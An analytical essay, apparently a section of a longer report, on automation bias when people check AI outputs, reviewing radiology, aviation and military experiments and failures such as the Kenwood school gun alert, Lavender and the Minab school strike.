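Checking takes effort, and an automated aid makes it tempting to skip. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the radiologists fixated less often and looked for less time, and the median share of cancers they detected fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Looking for less time isn't always a mistake, though. In the aneurysm study, the software cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds, and the radiologists found more of the real aneurysms.

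People may also treat the computer as an authority that knows something they don't. Unlike someone saving effort, they may look at the contrary evidence and still discount it. Displaying the second camera angle more prominently could help an analyst who never looked at it, but it would do little for one who looked, saw a farm truck and decided the software must have a reason for calling it military.

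Institutions can reinforce this deference. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, for fear of legal consequences. Another said that a marked finding unsettles the doctors who ordered the scan, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing. Ordering another scan may be rational for the radiologist even when the patient doesn't need it. An analyst who fears blame for rejecting a real target has a similar reason to approve doubtful ones.

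A third mechanism is shared responsibility. People tend to put in less effort when they work in a group, and Skitka suggests, according to Aviation Today, that they do the same when a computer is part of the team. In her experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more of its wrong instructions. The correlation was strong (0.66), but the feeling may not have caused the errors.

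Pairs of students made about as many omission and commission errors as students working alone when Skitka tested 48 of each on the same task, all with the aid. The second student in each pair also had to do sums, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The result may therefore not apply to a second reviewer with no other duties, though few headquarters have one.

Workload and time pressure make all these shortcuts more attractive. An automated aid may not relieve that pressure. Skitka's students found the task just as difficult with the aid as without it, and they steered no better. An aid can even add work. AuntMinnie reports that mammograms with four or more AI marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none. However, Kahn and colleagues note that workload, stress and task difficulty can either worsen automation bias or reduce it.

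### Rare errors

People are also bad at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 without any automation. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures, similar to X-rays of luggage, for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained a tool, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

One explanation is that people who keep finding nothing give up each search sooner. Another is that they change their criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they answer "yes". Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that false alarms fell as misses rose, which a stricter criterion would produce.

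Haste could also be responsible. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff repeated the task with 20 people and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer. When tools appeared in 2 per cent of pictures, people without the key missed 31 per cent of them and people with it missed 10 per cent. Searchers had noticed many of the "missed" tools a moment after pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the problem would affect radiologists, who usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while the people in the experiment spent under three seconds on a picture.

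A later experiment suggests that it does affect them. Wolfe and two colleagues had radiologists read 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer. Over many months, the researchers also mixed the same 100 cases into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed about 30 per cent of these cancers in ordinary work, more than twice the share they missed when half the cases showed cancer. So although Fleck and Mitroff's correction key is useful against slips, haste can't be the whole explanation.

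The effect can be extreme for individual types of object. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game in which players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that airport screeners also miss rare targets more often, that drivers are less likely to notice rare hazards, and that the effect has proved hard to reduce.

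A reviewer checking accurate software is looking for something rare, the software's mistakes. If 98 flags in 100 are right, "approve" is nearly always the correct answer, and the reviewer can drift towards approving every flag. In Wolfe's experiments, volunteers more often reported a target that wasn't there when targets were very common. Similarly, a reviewer who has just confirmed 200 military trucks may need less evidence to confirm the next one. This is an inference from searches done without an automated aid, but it fits what happened in the cockpit experiments.

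### Why better software can be harder to check

More accurate software produces fewer wrong labels, but the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them. In this example, which uses invented catch rates, a reviewer examines 1,000 flags from each of three versions of the same software.

| Wrong flags in 1,000 | Share the reviewer catches | Wrong flags approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
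| 10 | 30% | 7 |

Halving the software's errors more than doubles the number that the reviewer approves. With the best version, the reviewer approves slightly fewer errors than at the start, but catches only three. Better software can therefore make the whole system safer or more dangerous, depending on how steeply the reviewer's catch rate falls. An army can't assume that a catch rate measured on an early version still holds after an upgrade.

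The rate could fall because checking becomes less rewarding. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each flag finds an error about every five minutes if one flag in ten is wrong, but only about every eight hours if one in 1,000 is wrong, and may then reasonably doubt that checking is worth the effort. The remaining errors may also be the hardest for people to see.

An aid's reputation for accuracy can have the same effect as experience of its accuracy. In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions followed fewer of them. Many of the radiologists in the aneurysm study assumed the manufacturer had tuned the program to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss. They also said having the program encouraged complacency.

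### Radiologists given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on medical images. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Next to each image they showed a rating that they had chosen themselves but presented as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

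When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, 24.8 per cent among moderately experienced ones and 45.5 per cent among the very experienced.

The fall is so large that bias very likely explains much of it, but exactly how much is uncertain. Every reader saw suggestions throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have rated those images without them. Neighbouring categories on the scale can also be hard to tell apart, so a suggestion could sway the choice between them. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and users would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong on 12 images in 40.

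The aneurysm study is a better guide to current practice because Kim and colleagues used a commercial program and its real mistakes. The program's false alarms clearly swayed the inexperienced radiologists, who recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for harmless spots, up from nine without the software. Moderately experienced radiologists shifted a little, but by no more than chance could explain. The very experienced ones rated 19 of 30 spots as certainly harmless both with and without the software.

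The same program also helped radiologists find real aneurysms. As a group, they detected 97 per cent with it and 88 per cent without it, and they correctly cleared 79 per cent of healthy patients in both cases. The inexperienced readers improved most, from detecting 69 per cent of the aneurysms to detecting all of them.

Automation bias therefore persists with current systems, but the evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence for benefit. Sánchez points out that the evidence for benefit comes from large randomised trials. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, reading with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared the same proportion of women without cancer. The evidence for harm comes mostly from smaller or non-randomised studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the harms are.

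These findings are compatible because a screening trial measures performance over all cases, most of which the software gets right, while a bias experiment focuses on the cases it gets wrong. Average performance is the right measure for a hospital whose patients change little from month to month, but a poor one for an army that moves its software to a new region or faces an enemy trying to deceive the software, which may then make many errors while reviewers trust it as much as before.

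### Are experts immune?

The most encouraging finding on experts is that the very experienced aneurysm readers' ratings did not change, but there were only three of these readers, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers resisted wrong advice better than less experienced readers did, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were professionals. Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

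*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* extends the finding to chest X-rays, where clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Pathologists using an AI assistant did better overall but followed its wrong suggestions on difficult cases.

Expertise probably helps when it gives someone a firm opinion to weigh against the software's output. A neuroradiologist who knows what a harmless loop in an artery looks like doesn't need to rely on the program to identify it. That protection weakens when the image is too poor for even an expert to judge. It also does little against omission errors if the expert never looks at the area the software left unmarked. Wolfe describes an experiment in which only four of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for small nodules reported a picture of a gorilla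 that the researchers had inserted.

Inexperienced staff are also the people the software helps most. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 study of software that finds collapsed lungs, states that correct alerts are most useful, and wrong ones most harmful, to junior doctors. But the study's emergency specialists also improved markedly on subtle cases. Letting only experts use the software would therefore lose much of its benefit without removing the risk.

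Knowledge of AI is not enough to prevent automation bias either. Sánchez reviews a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

### Do explanations cure the bias?

Developers often propose that software show its reasons, for instance with a heat map highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the label. This could expose some errors. If a model labelled a vehicle as a tank because of the tracks in the sand, the map would highlight the sand, and an attentive reviewer might notice.

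However, this works only if the reviewer examines the explanation, which takes time and effort, and people rely on the aid partly to save both. The students in Skitka's experiment had perfectly accurate instruments on the same screen, which were better than an explanation, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

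An explanation can also make a wrong label more convincing. If the software labels a farm truck as military, the heat map may highlight the cab and wheels. The reviewer can see that the software based its label on the truck, but learns nothing about who owns it.

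## Experiments on soldiers and target identification

Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from students, pilots and radiologists, none of whom were choosing targets. Soldiers might be less prone to it because they train for decisions about force, or more prone because they also train to act fast and trust their equipment. A few recent experiments have given military tasks to civilians, cadets and Israeli military personnel. They generally found less deference to software than the cockpit experiments did, and some of the researchers conclude that soldiers are more likely to ignore an algorithm than to obey it. Whether that holds in a real targeting cell depends on what the experiments asked people to do.

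### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They deliberately chose members of the public because they saw no reason to think that the fairly junior staff who identify aircraft would judge the pictures differently from anyone else.

Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by a few visible features, and did five practice rounds with feedback. In each of the ten timed rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds to label an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. A "team member" then usually gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers chose at random whether this adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether they described it as extensively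 tested or still in training, and whether its opinion was right.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people changed their answer, and compared this with an index of each person's AI background. The index combined a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and their experience with programming and AI products. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with middling scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

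The curve shows reliance, not over-reliance, because it includes switches after both good and bad advice. The fall at high scores is also based on relatively few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the adviser was extensively tested, people changed their answers most often for a human, but when it was still in training, they did so more often for an algorithm. Sensibly, people who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice less often (18 per cent of the time) than those who got none right (over 25 per cent).

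### Cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful participant could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's wings and tail.

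The cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Both groups failed to act on correct advice in about 45 per cent.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer despite correct advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
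| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |

The lower rates of following wrong advice appear to be calculated over all easy rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times in 516 rounds, but the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. The model in the second row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Its rates are about twice as high mainly because it divides by about half as many rounds. For example, 20 errors in 258 rounds is 7.8 per cent, close to the model's 8.3.

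Even the model's rates may understate how persuasive the wrong advice was. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice agreed with anyone whose first answer was wrong and could mislead only those whose first answer was right. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice, members of the public gave up a right answer after wrong advice roughly one time in three, and the cadets roughly one time in nine.

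A bigger problem with the 45 per cent figure is that it probably counts many cases of agreement with the software as algorithm aversion. About 258 of the cadets' rounds would have come with correct advice, and the study counts algorithm aversion in 229 of them. Since the cadets were usually right on their own, in many of those 229 rounds they probably had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, but these counts don't establish that. They acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

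### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped the cadets, though they say they can't prove it. The AI part of this explanation has little support in their model, where being a cadet predicted fewer errors but scoring higher on AI background did not. Practice scores made no significant difference either.

Effort is another possible explanation. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, even with no time limit and nothing hidden. Some of them may not have understood the task or cared about it, and people who answer carelessly may also change their answers carelessly. The cadets were volunteers who earned a tiny course bonus, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

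The surveys were also three years apart, and the public took the test in 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT became common. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that most people's understanding of AI has probably changed little.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random in both cases, so the description had no connection with accuracy. Relying on such descriptions is useful only if the claims made about real software are true.

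Cadets are not serving targeting staff. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (Defense One, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

The procedure also made bad advice easier to resist, because everyone committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Maven's users, by contrast, see the yellow box as soon as they look at the image. The test couldn't detect omission errors either. Every round required an identification, so nobody could overlook an aircraft because the software had failed to mark it.

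### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that were closer to soldiers' real work. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, an Israeli-American team, replicated the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting. Participants judged proposed strikes using intelligence from either the AI system or human analysts. The researchers also tested the effect of showing more of the information behind a recommendation.

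Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from the AI, particularly when the strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The extra information narrowed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that it "eliminated the gap". The paper's abstract says only that it reduced algorithm aversion, as reproduced by the security researcher Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

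This is good evidence that the personnel did not defer to a recommendation just because it came from a machine. But neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions any wrong recommendations, so the experiments may not have tested whether participants could catch errors. Without a correct answer for each strike, a lower approval rate could reflect either unreasonable distrust of good intelligence or sensible caution about bad intelligence.

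According to the project page for Shereshevky, Gross and Shandler's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a key question was whether decision-makers would defer more to AI-generated intelligence than to human assessments. That comparison alone does not show whether they trust the AI too much. Suppose officers approve 80 per cent of human recommendations and 70 per cent of the AI's, but only half of each are sound. The officers would trust the AI less than they trust their colleagues, but they would still approve too many of its recommendations.

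The effect of the extra information is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the abstract, it led to more thoughtful evaluations. If it also led to more approvals, that would be an improvement when the recommendations were sound but dangerous when they were not.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes an Australian simulation that did include wrong labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to play a gunner who protects a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In one series, a stranger in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past the patrol with a gun or a phone. The trainees could shoot by clicking the mouse, but their orders allowed it only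 after a "positive identification" of hostile intent.

Some clips had boxes and labels like those that commercial recognition software produces, and the rest had none. The labels were correct in some clips and incorrect in others. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

The trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. But the warning probably isn't the whole explanation, because Skitka's students also knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The students had to look away from one task to check a gauge, whereas the trainees could check a label with almost no effort because the object was right beside it.

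*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a longer report on the same experiments, limits its conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident in what they see. But that confidence was not always justified. In the first series, trainees did much worse when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, a standard way of estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, they imply that in the sharper footage trainees decided correctly about nine times in ten with the rifle and three times in ten with the camera. They often shot people they should have spared, and correct labels did not measurably help.

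The experiment gives some evidence that soldiers may ignore useful software. With 81 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction, and it can't show what happens when the picture is too poor for the gunner to judge unaided.

### Does aversion or bias dominate?

Shereshevsky argues that fears of automation bias go further than the evidence supports. Legal and ethical scholars often assume that officers will approve AI recommendations without scrutiny, but they rarely cite experiments on military decisions and often overlook findings that people become reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Shereshevsky also calls the Israeli result a single study "with clear limitations". Dobos and colleagues likewise argue that disregard for AI advice may be a real and persistent problem.

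In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) warn that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight of targeting. The best experiments supporting such warnings come from aviation and medicine, and none of the experiments on military personnel found strong deference to AI.

Critics reply that a survey leaves out the conditions that make people stop checking, chiefly fatigue, volume, pressure from commanders and habit. The West Point test had only ten timed rounds and took about 12 minutes, far shorter than a shift in a targeting cell. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised the problem of speed at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

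Pressure also builds as a war goes on. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks a force is working through its prepared target list and commanders start demanding more. Survey participants don't face this pressure. They may also be more careful because they know researchers are watching, as one reader of Schneier's post suggested. The reader pointed to reports that Israeli operators approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds.

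However, an officer whose decision could kill a family might be more suspicious of an algorithm than a survey participant would be, and the Israeli personnel did become more reluctant as the expected harm to civilians increased.

The most serious gap is that the West Point test could not show the effect of habit. The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, and each cadet received wrong advice in an easy round only about once. No cadet could develop the trust that comes from seeing software get hundreds of labels right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. New users may therefore start out averse to the software and become biased toward it as they see it perform reliably, in which case the findings of the surveys and the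 cockpit experiments would both be accurate, but for different stages of use.

An organisation can also cause the same errors even when the individual is unbiased. Kahn and colleagues note that if senior officers write standing procedures instructing staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers. A survey of individual judgement would not detect this.

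Shereshevsky is sceptical about automation bias but sees a greater danger in the number of lawful targets that AI systems can produce. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process finds 100 such targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. The experiments haven't tested that kind of volume.

### What a decisive experiment would measure

Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an experiment that varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technology to test service members' willingness to work with it. Such a study can help a military choose equipment that its troops will accept. But willingness to use a system doesn't show whether someone will notice its mistakes, so more surveys of attitudes won't settle the dispute.

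A decisive experiment would use analysts and officers from working targeting cells, on software they already know. The researchers would need to know the correct answer for every image, which rules out much combat footage but not exercises with known targets. They would plant errors about as often as the real software makes them and have participants work full shifts over several weeks. Wolfe and two colleagues did something similar when they mixed known cancers into a hospital's daily screening.

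Each analyst would judge comparable images without the software, with its label visible from the start, and with its label visible only after they had answered. The researchers would then measure:

- how many wrong labels analysts approve, compared with how often they make the same mistakes alone;
- how many correct labels they reject when their own first answer was different;
- how many real targets they miss when the software has marked nothing;
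- how often they open a second source before approving.

To test the effect of command pressure, the researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the cells a daily quota of targets and let the others work at their own pace.

The experiment would have to be large because errors would be rare. If two labels in 100 are wrong, an analyst would have to review 1,000 labels to see 20 errors. Fifty analysts who each reviewed that many would have 1,000 chances in total to catch an error, compared with about 260 for the West Point cadets.

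If analysts approved many more wrong labels with the software than they produced alone, and the difference grew over the weeks, the critics would be right about habit. If the difference stayed near zero while analysts kept rejecting correct labels, armies would have more reason to worry about soldiers ignoring good software. A difference that appeared only when analysts had quotas would suggest that the commanders who set them were responsible.

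## Cases in which the human check failed

No experiment has yet reproduced the pressure of a real war, or of a real alarm about a gun in a school. Actual failures happened under that pressure. Like the Kabul strike, they can't show how often human verification fails, but they can show where it broke down. Four questions help to separate verification from rubber-stamping:

- What did the person see?
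- How long did they have?
- Could they refuse?
- Did a refusal reach whoever acted?

The last question is easy to overlook, because a check can fail even when the reviewers get the answer right.

### A cancelled alarm at a Baltimore County school

In October 2025, software that scans school camera footage for guns misidentified a crumpled crisp packet as a firearm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The packet belonged to Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student. In WMAR's *BCPS AI cleared of bias after chips bag triggers gun alert*, Allen recalls about eight police cars arriving and officers getting out with their guns pointed.

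The software, made by Omnilert, monitors more than 7,000 cameras in the county's schools. East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun* gives the school system's description of the human check. Trained safety staff look at the image behind each alert. If they validate the alert, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody is supposed to do anything more.

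The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, published the school system's timeline of the evening:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Safety staff and a state school-safety official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | Police arrive, after a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

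The reviewers had therefore cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the police came. They had the image and the authority to reject the alert, and they took a minute or two to decide.

But the system also alerts staff in the school building, for their awareness. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to the inspector general's report, which The Banner quotes, the principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact the safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds. The reviewers' decision kept their own department from calling the police, but anyone else who had received the alert could still act on it.

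By the time it reached the police, a camera algorithm's doubtful match had also become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer could not tell from that description that the report came from software or that trained reviewers had already rejected it.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the system, although Allen's family had alleged it. The report recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff read them in Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages. Both recommendations concern who learns that an alert has been rejected, the step at which this check failed.

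### Patriot and Vincennes

Two older cases involve radar instead of cameras, and people often cite them for opposite lessons.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the crew believed they were under attack. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had queried the jet's identification transponder and received no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms, and their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture.

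Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded in 2005 that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust the software.

The crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but they had almost no information to justify refusing. If the system's label had been correct, waiting could also have got them killed. Automation bias may have contributed, but a crew without it might have made the same decision with the same information.

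On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The story is usually told that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked an airliner and the crew overruled it. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

The US Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports much of this version. The recorded Aegis data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them and transmitting a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.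 The investigators thought that stress had led men who expected an attack to distort the data without realising it.

Aegis measured the airliner's altitude and transponder code correctly but never identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew had marked it as "unknown, assumed enemy". The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so he depended on what others called out, and the correct data didn't reach him.

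The machine was wrong about the Tornado and the people were wrong about Flight 655, so always trusting one or the other would not have saved both the Tornado's crew and the airliner's passengers. Both firing crews needed to see independent evidence in time. The crew in Kuwait needed the wider air picture, and the crew in the Gulf needed the airliner's altitude.

### The claims about Lavender

The most widely cited allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people using data such as their contacts, instead of recognising them in images. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm that the target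 was male. They also said the army had approved this use of Lavender after a sample check found the system right about 90 per cent of the time.

At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. Confirming that someone is a man would remove few of those errors, because it does not test whether he is a militant. By the officers' account, they could refuse but did not examine the evidence that might have given them a reason to, which made the check close to pure rubber-stamping.

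The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Officers could have been formally required to examine every target and still have spent 20 seconds on each, so the denial does not fully answer the allegation. But the accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how common the practice was across the army. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and which other sources they opened, would be much better evidence.

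### Minab: how a school stayed in the target database

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during classes.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final figure of 156, which includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the group identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In March, Iranian officials reported at least 175 dead, according to The New York Times (2026), and Iranian state media later put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. The two lower figures are probably more reliable because they come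 from itemised counts and nearly agree.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate school entrance. By 2018 the school's painted walls, football pitch and playground markings were visible from above, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

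An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but this made no difference. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, the analyst used a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, where the building was still listed as a naval facility. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

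The analyst's note resembles the cancelled alert at Kenwood. In both cases somebody looked at the evidence and reached the right conclusion, but the people who acted didn't know about it. The message at Kenwood was about 11 minutes old when the principal reported the alert, while the note at Minab had been in the wrong system for about seven years.

The New York Times reported in March that officers at Central Command then created the strike coordinates from the outdated data, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. The Decoder cites the newspaper's finding that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the site already looked like a school. Someone checking only that the buildings and coordinates matched the record would have found no discrepancy, but might have noticed the playground by studying the image itself.

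### The last checks before the strike

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, draws on interviews with former military leaders to describe how the US military usually reviews deliberate targets, which staff choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The Minab complex would have been one of these. Central Command keeps a list of such targets, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can have the target examined further with computer vision, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab.

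In that procedure, the software best at finding changes runs only after a person suspects a change. A reviewer looking at an old picture and a record that agreed with it had little reason to ask for the comparison.

Another process, target vetting, tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has publicly confirmed whether Central Command did it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

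The reviewers may have had a more direct warning. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". If the sources are right, the officials knew that the record was too old to rely on and could have held the target back until someone had checked it, even if they did not know that the building was a school.

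The speed of the strikes made human checks harder. The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that staff had added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, each with large amounts of intelligence to review. According to Erfan's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, personnel had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts, and Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes.

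The military had also cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. Erfan reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's orders reduced the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site.

If civilian-harm staff had divided 1,000 targets among themselves and worked through the last 48 hours without a break, one person would have had less than three minutes for each target, while ten people would have had almost half an hour. Three minutes might be enough to compare a record with a picture, but half an hour would also leave time to search for the site in public sources, such as the Iranian business listings where, Albergotti notes, Reuters found the school.

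The cuts removed the people whose task was to ask who else might be at a target, while everyone else checked whether the target matched its file. The old team still might not have saved the school, since earlier reviewers had more time and missed it too.

### What staff expected Maven to catch

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. As Erfan summarises it, the officials described a combination of outdated intelligence, reduced civilian protection and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

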